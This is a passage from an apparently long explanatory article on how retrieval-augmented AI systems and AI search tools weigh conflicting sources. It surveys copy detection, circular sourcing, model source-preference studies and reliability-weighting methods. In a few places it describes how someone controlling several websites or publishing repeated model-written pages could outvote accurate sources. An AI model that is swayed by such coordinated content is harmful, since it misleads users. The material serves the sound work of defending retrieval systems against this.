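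Barnett answers with a case in which nobody copies and nobody is irrational. Millions of people tell the sex of a chicken from its strut, and Dawn tells it from its head movements. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and no one ever misapplies them. When the millions say "male" and Dawn says "female", an onlooker should consider the two answers equally likely, because the millions all had to give the same answer. Barnett concludes that a further opinion adds nothing if an onlooker could have predicted it with certainty from the first.

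By the same reasoning, agreement between sources that tend to make different mistakes is stronger evidence than agreement between independent sources. If two students each get five out of six questions right, an answer from one deserves 83% confidence, and the same answer from both deserves 96% if their mistakes are independent. If the students are weak on different topics, they will seldom make the same mistake, and a shared answer deserves more than 96%. A builder choosing a second source might therefore prefer one whose mistakes differ from the first source's over a slightly more accurate one.

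### Majorities and common causes

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose an odd number of people vote on a yes-or-no question, their votes are independent, and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right. The probability that the majority is right then rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of 3 is right about 65% of the time, a majority of 11 about 75%, and a majority of 101 about 98%.

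A secret ballot does not make votes independent in the required sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never meet can still share evidence, concepts and methods, and that a hot room can impair everyone's judgment at once. Dietrich and List's *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* applies this to courts, where the jurors' votes depend on the same testimony and exhibits. If that evidence would mislead a careful juror in one case out of ten, adding jurors cannot make the majority right more than about 90% of the time.

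Theorists have tried to preserve independence by considering only cases with the same common causes. According to the encyclopedia, this creates a new difficulty because the evidence in some of those cases is misleading, so each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, and majorities of larger groups do worse. If each voter has a 40% chance of being right, the majority in a group of 101 is right only about 2% of the time. In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four notions of independence and argue that the right one depends on how people came to their opinions.

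Web pages about Halvern Bridge may have such a common cause even if none of their authors copied another. Every author could have read the same old road sign. A system that takes the majority figure from 50 pages would then be relying on a single source, the sign.

### Detecting copies from shared errors

Database researchers worked on this problem before modern language models existed, because they wanted to merge tables from many websites. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009) compared detecting copied data to catching cheats in a multiple-choice quiz. Pupils can reach the same right answers by studying, but if they share wrong answers, they have probably copied. The researchers collected 24,364 listings of computer science books from 876 online bookstores and found 471 pairs of stores that had at least ten books in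 common and were very likely to be dependent.

*Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015) sets out the method as a calculation. Suppose two sites list bridge limits, each site is right 80% of the time, and each bridge has ten equally likely wrong limits. The calculation compares the possibility that the sites are independent with the possibility that the second copies half its entries from the first.

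| What the two sites print | Probability if independent | Probability if the second copies | Ratio in favour of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true limit | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1.125 |
| The same false limit | 0.004 | 0.102 | 25.5 |
| Different limits | 0.356 | 0.178 | 0.5 |

Suppose the sites both cover 20 bridges and differ on three. If the other 17 entries are all correct, the ratios multiply to about 0.93, which is very slight evidence against copying. If two of those 17 are shared errors, the result is about 476 to 1 in favour of copying.

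The method has to find the errors before it can use them, and sources that copy one another can outvote accurate ones. In an example from Dong and colleagues, five databases list the employers of five researchers, and two of the databases copied from a third. A simple vote gets three of the five employers wrong. According to *Scaling up Copy Detection* (2015), the program therefore starts by treating all sources as equally accurate, then repeatedly estimates which sources copied, which values are true and how accurate each source is until the estimates settle. To decide which of two sources copied the other, it compares each one's accuracy on the entries they share with its accuracy elsewhere. A source that is much more accurate on the shared entries than elsewhere probably copied them.

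The table assumes that mistakes are spread evenly, which is often false. If every mistaken site prints the old limit, two independent sites share an error far more often, and the ratio for a shared error falls from 25.5 to 3. Berti-Equille and colleagues therefore treat shared values that used to be true as weaker evidence of copying than shared values that were never true.

*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that the method also becomes ineffective when sites copy from a good source, because they share few errors. The copied values are mostly right, but if the council makes a typing error on one notice, 40 undetected copies will look like 40 confirmations of it. The survey also describes later work that models both copying and other correlations between sources.

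A retrieval system that fetches four passages for one question has too little data for this method. A builder could instead run it in advance on sites that cover the same bridges, companies or medicines, and store the likely copying relationships with the index. For ordinary prose, the builder could also look for repeated wording, links and phrases such as "according to the council". Paraphrased copies lose the repeated wording but usually keep any wrong figures.

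### Claims that return to Wikipedia

Circular sourcing means citing a copy of a claim as evidence for the original. Shortly before Karl-Theodor zu Guttenberg became Germany's economics minister in February 2009, somebody added "Wilhelm" to the long list of his first names on German Wikipedia. Several news outlets, including *Der Spiegel*'s website, published the invented name. When Wikipedia's editors questioned the name, one of them cited the *Spiegel* article as proof.

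A slower case began in 2008, when an American student jokingly added "Brazilian aardvark" to English Wikipedia as another name for the coati, a relative of the raccoon. British newspapers and a university press book later used the name, and the Wikipedia article eventually cited a newspaper as a source for it. The joke became partly true because enough people started calling the animal that, whereas the newspapers that misprinted Guttenberg's name did not change his actual name.

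In both cases, editors followed the usual rule and cited a published source with some reputation for checking facts. That reputation was a poor guide because the journalists seem to have relied on Wikipedia for this detail. If they would have printed the name whether or not it was genuine, their reports had a likelihood ratio of 1.

Wikipedia keeps a dated record of every edit, so an editor can see when a claim first appeared and look for a source published earlier. An earlier source cannot have taken the claim from that edit. A later one may still be independent, but the editor needs some other sign that its author checked the claim, such as an interview or an official document. Most websites have no public edit history, and a page's displayed date may only be that of its last update. A retrieval system would often need archived copies to make the same comparison.

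### AI-written sources

Language models can create these loops without a hoaxer or a careless journalist. When the AI-written Grokipedia launched in October 2025, some of its articles were close copies of Wikipedia's. A system that found the same date of birth in both encyclopedias would often have only one independent source for it. Even a newly written article may repeat an error that the model learned from Wikipedia, with no shared wording or link to reveal its origin.

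English Wikipedia's decision to deprecate Grokipedia makes it harder for such errors to return directly, but they could still return through a newspaper that used Grokipedia without mentioning it.

AI search tools cite many pages that a language model probably wrote. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, put 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary web interfaces. The questions came from real users of similar tools, and the researchers left out those about countries other than the United States. The answers cited 26,266 different pages, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classed 3,056 of these, about 16%, as likely or highly likely to be AI-generated.

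The flagged share of cited pages was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. By subject, it was 16.3% for health, 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics. These percentages are probably too low, because the totals include pages that the researchers could not read.

Allaham and Diakopoulos treat 16% as a lower bound. In their tests, Pangram flagged none of 200 human texts and all 200 texts that they had generated with recent models. But it missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. The researchers could not confirm that AI wrote all 105, so the true miss rate may be lower. They also could not verify the flags on the cited pages. They checked 200 flagged pages by hand and found no disclosure of AI authorship on any of them.

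An AI-written page can be accurate, and the audit did not check whether the flagged pages were true or had copied one another. But pages from the same model may resemble Barnett's chicken-sexers, who all use one method. Suppose ten publishers ask one model whether a bridge is closed, and it gives them all the same answer, with a likelihood ratio of 4. Together the ten pages justify odds of 4 to 1, but a system that treated them as independent reports would calculate odds of about a million to 1. Someone who wanted to mislead the system could publish ten such pages deliberately.

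Rating whole websites would catch only some of these pages. The flagged pages came from 1,754 sites, two-thirds of which had just one. The 25 sites that the tools cited most often accounted for 2.9% of the flagged pages, so a builder who vetted only those sites would miss nearly all of them.

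## Which sources language models and AI search tools favour now

If a builder sets no rule for weighing sources, the language model will still favour some sources over others because of what it learned in training. Researchers have studied this by asking a model how credible a source is, giving it conflicting documents to see which answer it chooses, or recording which pages a search tool cites. These tests can give different results for the same system. An assistant might rate the county council far above the truck-route site, but answer "18 tonnes" because two of the passages it retrieved give that figure, and still cite the council.

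### Conflicts between invented sources

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how the type of source affects a model's answer. They invented the facts and the sources so that anything a model had learned about a particular newspaper would not affect the results. They took 373 fictional people, organisations, buildings and other entities and changed one detail at a time, producing 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about a single fact, such as somebody's profession. They then attributed the tables to made-up government agencies, newspapers, social media users or private individuals, and asked 13 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) which answer was right.

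They measured preference by comparing the model's answer with and without the source labels:

source preference = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives A, the answer in one of the tables, a probability of 55% when neither table has a source. When A's table is attributed to a government agency and the other table to a social media user, the probability rises to 70%. The preference for the agency is the difference, 15 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any tendency to choose A for other reasons. The researchers also showed every pair in both orders, since a model may favour an option because of its position.

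All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one without. The overall ranking put government first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. Models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and users with more followers, but a person's age, sex or academic title made little difference.

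This ranking would help in the Halvern Bridge case, where the council deserves more trust than the forum. But it ranks sources by authority, and a ministry may be the worst source on its own failures. Schuster and colleagues note that interest groups can capture institutions, and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than institutions.

### What repetition does to the ranking

The researchers then put one government table against a social media claim that was repeated or came from more than one user.

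| What supports the social media answer | Average change in source preference |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| The same table twice, from one user | 30.0 points |
| One table attributed to two users | 6.2 points |

All the models switched to the social media answer in the first two cases but still favoured the government in the third. This is nearly the opposite of what the evidence justifies. Only the second user could have added independent support, yet the repeated table had about five times the effect of the second user's name.

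A plain retriever makes this worse, because passages with similar wording get similar scores and tend to arrive together.

Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility, adding that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". The instruction weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task) worked better. The researchers trained a copy of one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to answer conflicts containing a repeated table the way the original model had answered them without the repetition. They also penalised the copy, less heavily, for departing from the original on ordinary conflicts. They trained it on newspapers and private individuals and tested it on government agencies and social media users.

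When an unattributed claim competed with one from a government source, the training and a prompt about credibility together cut the effect of repeating the unattributed claim from 45.9 points to 9.6, a reduction of 79.2%. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When the competing claim came from a social media user, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2. Before training, the model had preferred the government to that user by only 3.4 points, so repetition had easily outweighed the source's identity.

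These experiments are much simpler than ordinary use. The models answered multiple-choice questions in English, and the researchers read the probabilities of the answer letters, so no model reasoned in writing before it chose. The evidence came in neat tables. Both answers were equally plausible, and a model might resist repetition better if the repeated claim were absurd. Forcing the models to choose probably had less effect on the ranking. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", 11 of the 13 models still produced the same order, though most models rarely chose it.

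### Models as raters of news outlets

A builder could also ask a model to rate sources in advance. Yang and Menczer (2023) tested this idea in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*. Their February 2025 revision covers nine models that OpenAI, Google and Meta released in 2024. They gave each model the web addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if it lacked information about the site. They compared these scores with a set that combines several expert ratings.

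They compared the rankings using a correlation that equals 1 when two raters put the sites in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the average correlation was 0.79 between models but 0.50 between models and experts. The models probably share training data, so a builder who asks three of them and takes the majority answer gets much less than three independent opinions.

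Larger models more often declined to rate obscure sites, while smaller ones made more mistakes. Five of the nine models mistook the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which has a similar web address.

Yang and Menczer measured political slant by subtracting the experts' score from the model's. For seven of the nine models, this difference was higher for left-leaning American outlets than for right-leaning ones. Telling a model to identify as a Republican reversed the slant, and telling it to identify as an Independent usually reduced it. This method treats the experts as neutral, so it would miss any slant that the models and experts share.

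In *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026) compared three models' ratings of 47 American and German outlets with public surveys as well as expert ratings. The models' agreement with experts was consistently high, while their agreement with the public was weaker and more variable. Their ratings of American outlets were closest to the views of people on the centre-left, but the pattern for German outlets was mixed. Agreement with experts was higher than in the larger study, which used different models and a different sample, so the gap has several possible causes. The outlets' fame is not clearly one of them, since Yang and Menczer found no clear link between a site's popularity and the accuracy of its ratings.

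In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave the homepages of 2,302 outlets to Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, and compared the models' reliability ratings with those of NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites. The models correctly flagged between 85 and 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did less well on reliable ones, and GPT-4o mini wrongly rated a third of them unreliable. All three models made this mistake substantially more often with right-leaning outlets than with those in the centre or on the left.

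Loru and colleagues suspect that the models match words and reputations instead of evaluating the journalism. When asked to justify their verdicts, the models linked terms such as "local news" and "neutral language" with reliability, and "deep state" and politicians' names with unreliability. These explanations are weak evidence, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its rating. A second test gives stronger evidence, because the models reached most of their agreement with NewsGuard without reading anything on the outlet's site. On a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, Gemini scored 0.78 with only the outlet's web address and 0.85 with its homepage. GPT-4o mini scored 0.77 and 0.79.

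*Brand-as-Memory* (2026) reports a similar result for models that process images as well as text. An outlet's brand influenced their credibility judgments 1.79 times as much as the article's content did.

What a model learned in training about a source's reputation is of some use for rating it, since Wikipedia's editors also rely heavily on reputation. But that information stops when training ends, so the model could keep rating a site like CNET highly long after the site's standards had fallen. The model also has little information about the truck-route site, because hardly anyone has written about it.

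### When a rating does not affect the answer

A model may rate sources well but not apply those ratings when it answers a question. Schuster and colleagues prompted 13 models to say which of two invented sources was more credible, and compared the replies with the models' choices when sources conflicted. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was in the same direction as the choices and significantly stronger. In 38, it was in the opposite direction.

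Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found similar gaps with real sources. They showed 12 models two news stories or two research papers at a time, with the same meaning but different source names. When asked about accounts directly, GPT-4.1-Mini seemed to favour those with fewer followers, but it favoured those with more followers when it chose between stories. Telling models to disregard the source mostly failed.

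Newer models differ greatly in this respect. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, October 2026) tests 13 models on scenarios in which two observers disagree. Each scenario includes how often each observer has been right before. The researchers ask the model which observer has the better record and, in a separate request, which account to accept. They then swap the two records and see how much the second answer changes.

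| Model | Identified the better record | Change in choice after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points |

When two accounts differ only in their observers' records, a model should always choose the observer with the better record, as GPT-6 Sol did. GPT-5.4 identified the better record just as well but hardly used it in its choices. Changing whether the reports rested on independent evidence, however, moved GPT-5.4's choices by 70.2 points, compared with 0.7 for GPT-6 Sol. Replacing one model with another may therefore change how a system weighs sources, even if the builder leaves its rules unchanged.

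Instructions had more effect here than in the repetition experiments. When two Qwen models already had a structured record of the facts, adding an explicit principle for weighing evidence raised their sensitivity to track records by 39.2 and 47.2 points.

Models can also overlook bad evidence they are able to recognise. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, gave six models a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated a figure, such as customer retention. In some versions, one source backed its estimate with an impossible statistic, a 95% confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400. For a retention rate near 75%, the interval should be about 3.5 points wide.

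When Claude Opus 4.5 reviewed only this claim, it found the flaw every time. When the claim appeared in the thread, the model questioned the statistic in its written reasoning in only 15% of cases, and in 65% of those it still endorsed the source. Across the six models, impossible statistics added roughly 74% as much influence as valid ones.

Pradhan and Goley report that instructions to check the numbers made models sceptical in general, so that they discounted valid statistics along with impossible ones. That seems slightly too harsh on Opus 4.5. One such instruction reduced the influence of impossible statistics on that model by 0.24 and that of valid ones by only 0.05, on a scale where 0 means following the other sources and 1 means following the source in question.

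### What search agents select

Laboratory experiments that give models conflicting sources leave out the search itself. Song, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Source Preference in the Wild*, had 12 models search the live web for products, hotels and research papers. They compared results that met the same requirements and appeared at the same position in the list, and found that every model favoured some websites and avoided others. For example, ten of the 12 favoured Booking.com, and half avoided Expedia.

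These preferences often outweighed quality. The researchers examined pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other, counting only cases where the model selected just one of the two. The typical model chose the worse item 68% of the time when it came from a favoured site and the better item came from an avoided one. It chose the worse item 19% of the time when both sites were neutral, and 2% of the time when the favoured site had the better item and the avoided site had the worse one.

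When the researchers kept an item's title and description and changed only its source, models selected it more often under a favoured name. The favoured sites might also have had advantages that the requirements did not capture, such as easier returns. Supplying missing information reduced the preference, which suggests that models partly use the name to infer what is missing. That can be sensible when the name is informative, but here it often led them to choose a worse item for the user.

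### What chat assistants cite

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) examined the sources that four chat assistants cited when given 100 claims through their ordinary web interfaces in the second half of 2025. The claims came from fact-checkers' articles and concerned health, climate change, the war in Ukraine, American politics and local issues. The researchers wrote some prompts as a user who wanted to check the claim and others as a user who already believed it. They rated the cited sites mainly with Media Bias/Fact Check and left out sites without a rating.

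| Assistant | Credible citations | Non-credible citations | Conversations citing disinformation sites | Statements supported by cited pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 3.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 4% | 74.1% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 15% | 84.5% |

The low share of non-credible citations understates how many users would encounter one. GPT-5 cited about 20 pages per conversation and Perplexity about six, so even a low rate per citation put a disinformation site in roughly one in seven GPT-5 conversations. On the war in Ukraine, 4.6% of GPT-4o's citations were non-credible. The four assistants together cited about 130 disinformation sources on that subject, about three-quarters of which had ties to Russian propaganda outlets.

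Users' beliefs made a modest difference. GPT-4o's share of non-credible sources was 1.8% for users who wanted to check a claim and 2.7% for users who believed it.

GPT-5 switched itself into a slower "thinking" mode in 58 of 600 conversations. Its credible share was 85.8% in those conversations and 69.8% in the rest. Thinking mode may help it choose credible sources, but the sample is small, and GPT-5 may have switched modes on questions with better sources available.

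The choice of claims probably makes all four assistants look better than they are. A fact-checker had already written about every claim, so there was always at least one good page to find, and fact-checking sites supplied between 16 and 35% of the citations. There is no such page for a question about last week's rumour or about Halvern Bridge.

### AI search compared with ordinary search

*Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares six AI search tools with ordinary Google and Bing on 55,936 queries, most of them drawn from topics trending in the United States in July and August 2025. The AI tools cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, while a page of ordinary results listed an average of 10.3. Of all the websites that appeared, 37% came up only in AI answers.

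These different sources were not clearly better. On a credibility scale from −10 to 10, again based on Media Bias/Fact Check, the AI tools' sources averaged between 2.16 (Gemini) and 3.23 (Google's AI Mode), compared with 2.54 for ordinary Google and 4.38 for Bing. Security firms flagged between 0.23% and 0.34% of the AI tools' websites as malicious, about the same as for ordinary search.

A few websites have a large effect on the credibility averages. Wikipedia, which scores −0.9 on the scale, made up 41% of Gemini's citations. If it made up the same share of Gemini's rated citations, Gemini's other sources averaged about 4.3, almost the same as Bing's overall score. Bing's score is raised by bing.com, which scores 6.3 and made up 28% of the sites Bing cited. The ranking therefore depends heavily on whether one rating service is right about Wikipedia.

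The sources of all eight engines leaned slightly left on average, with scores ranging from −0.53 for ordinary Google to −1.25 for Grok on a scale from −10 to 10. The direction of the lean may depend on the country and the questions, since the system in the Icelandic study cited outlets with right-leaning audiences more often.

### Why rankings of the tools disagree

In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) found nearly the reverse of the order that Vykopal and colleagues had found. They collected 3,996 sources that 12 systems returned for 100 questions, including some about shopping and everyday life. A language model then graded each page from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including relevance, factual accuracy, neutrality, freshness, the authority of the site and the clarity of its layout. GPT-5 came first with 89.1 out of 100, ordinary Google seventh with 79.9, and Perplexity's Sonar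 Pro tenth with 78.5.

Both results could be right, because the studies differed in their questions and in what they scored. A page can lose marks in SourceBench for intrusive advertisements, which don't affect whether its claims are true. Even the "factual accuracy" grade partly measures authority, since a page earns full marks by supporting its claims with government, university or scientific sources.

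The lower places in the ranking also mean little. Only 3.5 points separate third place from twelfth. One of the researchers is affiliated with the company that owns Gensee, the third-place tool. Jin and colleagues trained the automatic grader on just 45 pages marked by two graduate students, and they report its accuracy on those same pages.

None of these audits shows which sources determined an answer. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns against treating citations as a complete record of retrieval, because tools visit pages they do not cite. A tool may also cite a page that does not support its statement. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) describes an analysis in which about 11% of 98,020 separate claims in AI answers had insufficient support.

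*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that chatbots' citation rates did not track their accuracy. When asked to cite sources for answers about the news, GPT-5 gave at least one link in 97.8% of its answers and Grok 4 in 88.1%. To check whether the council's page produced the answer "7.5 tonnes", a developer can remove that page from the retrieved passages, ask again and see whether the answer changes.

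## Ways to turn reliability into a weight

A builder who wants the council to outrank the truck-route site has to decide how to estimate each source's reliability and at which stage of the system to apply the estimate. The two decisions are largely separate. A builder could take ratings from Wikipedia's editors and use them to filter the index, or calculate ratings from the documents and use them to weight a vote. Even an accurate estimate may have almost no effect if it is applied at the wrong stage.

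### Ratings written by hand

The simplest method is to write a table. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, gave each type of source a *prior*, a trust score that applies before the system considers the particular page:

| Type of source | Prior |
|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed research | 0.95 |
| Government | 0.90 |
| Established news | 0.75 |
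| Organisation's report | 0.70 |
| Blog | 0.50 |
| User-generated | 0.40 |
| Unknown | 0.35 |
| AI-generated | 0.30 |

They chose these numbers as plausible assumptions about health information and did not measure any source's error rate. The table applies to every document, including those from a county council that no rating service covers. But it gives all governments 0.90, so a council that neglects its website gets the same score as one that updates it daily.

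Lists of named publishers are more precise but leave most sources out. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) mentions an older compromise from work on web spam, in which people vet a small set of pages and a program spreads trust from those pages along links. This method covers many more sites than a list can, and sites far from any vetted page drop sharply in the ranking.

### Ratings inferred from editors' behaviour

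Wikipedia's editors also judge sources implicitly, each time they remove a citation or leave it in place. In *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia*, D'Ignazi, Kaltenbrunner and colleagues (2026) tried to recover those judgments from the edit histories of 84,027 English articles and their versions in other languages. The articles covered climate change, COVID-19, biology, history and the media.

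For each website, they calculated 52 features that do not depend on the language of the article. Several measure *permanence*, or how long citations to the site survive. If an editor first cited a site 400 days ago and the article has cited it for 300 of those days, one of these measures is 300/400, or 0.75. Other features count the editors who added or removed citations to the site. They then trained a classifier to separate sources rated generally reliable on English Wikipedia's perennial sources list from those rated generally unreliable, deprecated or blacklisted.

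In English articles on climate change, the classifier identified 83% of the unreliable sites, and 83% of the sites it labelled unreliable were on the unreliable side of the list. A source was more likely to be reliable if it stayed in articles for a long time, and more likely to be unreliable if it was removed by registered rather than anonymous editors. The classifier did worst on history, where it identified 69% of the unreliable sites.

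Some of the classifier's mistakes help to explain what permanence measures. It labelled ResearchGate reliable, for example, but the list rates the site as generally unreliable because researchers post their own papers there and nobody reviews them. Editors often link to ResearchGate for a free copy of a paper that a journal has already reviewed, so they have no reason to remove the link. Permanence measures whether editors accept a source for the purposes they use it for, which is useful to know but isn't an error rate.

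The method is also partly circular, because editors use the list to decide which citations to remove, and the classifier then uses those removals to predict the list. When D’Ignazi and colleagues used only edits from before the list existed, the classifier was notably less accurate, even with the same amount of data. It still performed about as well as in other languages, so editors' behaviour carried some information before anybody wrote the ratings down.

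The features were much worse at predicting Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility ratings. Only 32% of the sites the classifier flagged had low credibility on that scale. Part of the problem may be the scale itself, which agrees only weakly with the perennial sources list. Even so, a builder should treat the classifier's output as a prediction of what Wikipedia's editors would think.

The method is most attractive for languages that have no list of their own, but its results there are mixed. A classifier trained only on English did worse than random guessing in over 70% of the languages with the fewest active editors. One trained on all languages together, with each feature converted to a rank, beat guessing in more than 65% of them. Specialist sources are also a problem, because many features raise a site's score for appearing in many articles. Halvern's county council would probably score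 poorly for that reason alone.

### Ratings calculated from agreement

A builder can also compare what different sources claim. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues at Google (2015) used 2.8 billion facts extracted from the web to score 119 million pages by how many of their facts seemed correct. Their model also estimated which errors came from the extraction program, so that a mistake such as a dropped decimal point would not lower a page's score if the program had made it.

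Hwang and colleagues, whose system draws a separate answer from each source, use a simpler method called RA-RAG, for "reliability-aware RAG". They took its central procedure from Li and Yu (2014), in *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing*, who had designed it to combine answers from unreliable online workers. Before the system goes into use, the builder prepares a set of factual questions. The program then works as follows:

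1. Give every source a weight of 1.
2. For each question, have a language model answer from each source's documents alone, or reply "I don't know" if they contain nothing relevant.
3. Group the answers that mean the same thing, add up the weights behind each group, and treat the answer with the largest total as correct.
4. Score each source by the share of its answers that match the winning ones, leaving out "I don't know".
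5. Turn each score ŵ into a new weight, v = Nŵ − 1, where N is the number of sources.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the weights stop changing.

In step 5, N stands for the number of different answers the sources might give. A source that guesses among N answers is right about 1/N of the time, so its weight is zero. A source that does worse than that gets a negative weight, so its support counts against an answer.

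Step 2 needs a safeguard, because otherwise a source could get credit for what the model remembers from training. In one test with irrelevant documents, the model still gave the correct answer 26% of the time. Hwang and colleagues added a program that replaces unsupported answers with "I don't know", which reduced the rate to 4%.

One of their examples asks when season 8 of the television series *Shameless* returns. Three of the six sources have no answer. The other three disagree:

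| Answer | Estimated reliability | Weight (6ŵ − 1) |
|---|---|---|
| "November 2018" | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| "11/2018" | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| "November 2017" | 0.89 | 4.34 |

A simple vote gives 2018 by two to one. The weighted vote gives 2017, the correct answer, by 4.34 to 1.48. The estimates are also close to the three sources' true reliabilities of 0.26, 0.29 and 0.86.

The researchers know the true values because they built the sources themselves, filling each with true and false documents in fixed proportions. The hardest test used nine sources. Some were "adversaries" that gave the truth 10% of the time, and the rest gave it 90%. The program estimated reliability from 200 questions, and the researchers then tested it on 1,400 others. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for one set of questions and one model, Llama 3 8B.

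| Adversaries among the nine | Ordinary RAG | Simple vote | RA-RAG | Vote using true reliabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61.2 | 74.0 | 73.7 | 74.5 |
| 4 | 45.8 | 63.4 | 69.6 | 69.9 |
| 5 | 40.9 | 55.7 | 67.2 | 67.0 |
| 7 | 29.4 | 32.7 | 55.8 | 55.8 |

Comparing sources could expose seven bad ones among nine because the adversaries rarely agreed with one another. Whenever a source was supposed to be wrong, the researchers picked one of nine false answers for it at random. Two reliable sources that both covered a question therefore gave the same answer about 81% of the time, while two adversaries did so only about 10% of the time. The reliable sources were a minority, but they were usually the largest group giving the same answer.

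A majority that makes the same mistakes would have the opposite effect. Suppose a builder tests five sources on 100 bridges, 40 of which have new weight limits. The council and the local newspaper are right about all 100. The truck-route site and two copies of it still show the old limits, so they are right about only 60. On the 40 changed bridges, the old limits win the first vote by three to two. The program then scores the truck-route site and its copies at 100% and the other two at 60%, the reverse of their real accuracy. Each of the three outdated sources gets a weight of 4 and each of the other two gets 2. The old limits win the next vote by 12 to 4, and the weights stop changing.

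Asking about more bridges would not help if the proportions stayed the same. Nobody in this example meant to deceive, but a person who controlled three websites could produce the same result on purpose. The builder could guard against this by detecting the copies and counting all three sites as one source. The council and the newspaper would then win every vote. Checking some of the answers by hand would also help, since the sites cannot outvote an answer the builder has already fixed.

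RA-RAG did fairly well on the few real sources that Hwang and colleagues tried. They checked claims by two politicians and a news account on X against results from Google News. The estimated reliabilities were 0.175, 0.539 and 0.660, compared with 0.165, 0.606 and 0.738 from fact-checks. The politicians' claims came from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, so there was probably plenty of good coverage. Hwang and colleagues expect specialised subjects to be harder because there are fewer sources to compare. They also warn that if someone hacks a reliable account and publishes falsehoods, the account would keep its old weight until the next update.

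### Ratings learned from feedback

A system already in use can learn from whether its answers turn out to be right. In *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain*, Lu, Tang and colleagues (2025) start each source with a score of 10. After an answer, their program estimates how much each retrieved document contributed, then adds that amount to the source's score if the answer was correct and subtracts it if wrong. A blockchain stores the scores so that no single administrator can quietly change them.

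They tested this on six sources after replacing between 0% and 100% of the correct text with random words. With a small Llama model, an ordinary system answered 30.6% of questions correctly. After 500 practice questions, the system with reliability scores reached 42.7%, close to the 44.2% that the ordinary system reached with clean documents.

Feedback requires somebody to know the right answer, as the experimenters did. A lorry driver may find out at the bridge whether an answer was right, but someone who asks about a drug's side effects may never find out. The score is also a running total rather than a rate. If all contributions count equally, a source that was right 600 times out of 1,000 gains 200 points, while one that was right ten times out of ten gains 10. To measure reliability, a builder would have to divide the score by the number of contributions.

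### Filtering

Once a builder has ratings, the bluntest way to use them is to search only approved sources. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* examines the benefits and drawbacks of this approach. Evrópuvefur is a government-funded but editorially independent service at the University of Iceland that answers questions about the European Union. Before a referendum planned for August 2026 on resuming membership talks, the researchers had Google's Gemini models answer 287 questions twice, once using about 670 articles that the service's editors had approved and once using a web search.

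Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers. They flagged at least one cited source, usually as untrustworthy, in 35% of the web-search answers they reviewed (65 of 187). In their comments, they mostly objected to partisan outlets and opinion pieces. They flagged a source in 6% of the answers based on approved articles, but this figure isn't comparable, because they could flag those articles only for being out of date.

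The approved articles dated from 2011 to 2013 and often had nothing on the current debate. Reviewers judged that 91.5% of the web-search answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of those from the approved articles. When the articles lacked enough information, the answer usually said so. Among answers that did address the question, reviewers considered 87% of those from the approved articles publishable with minor edits, compared with 72% of those from the web. These two groups covered different questions, so the comparison is rough, but the filter seems to have reduced the service's coverage more than its quality.

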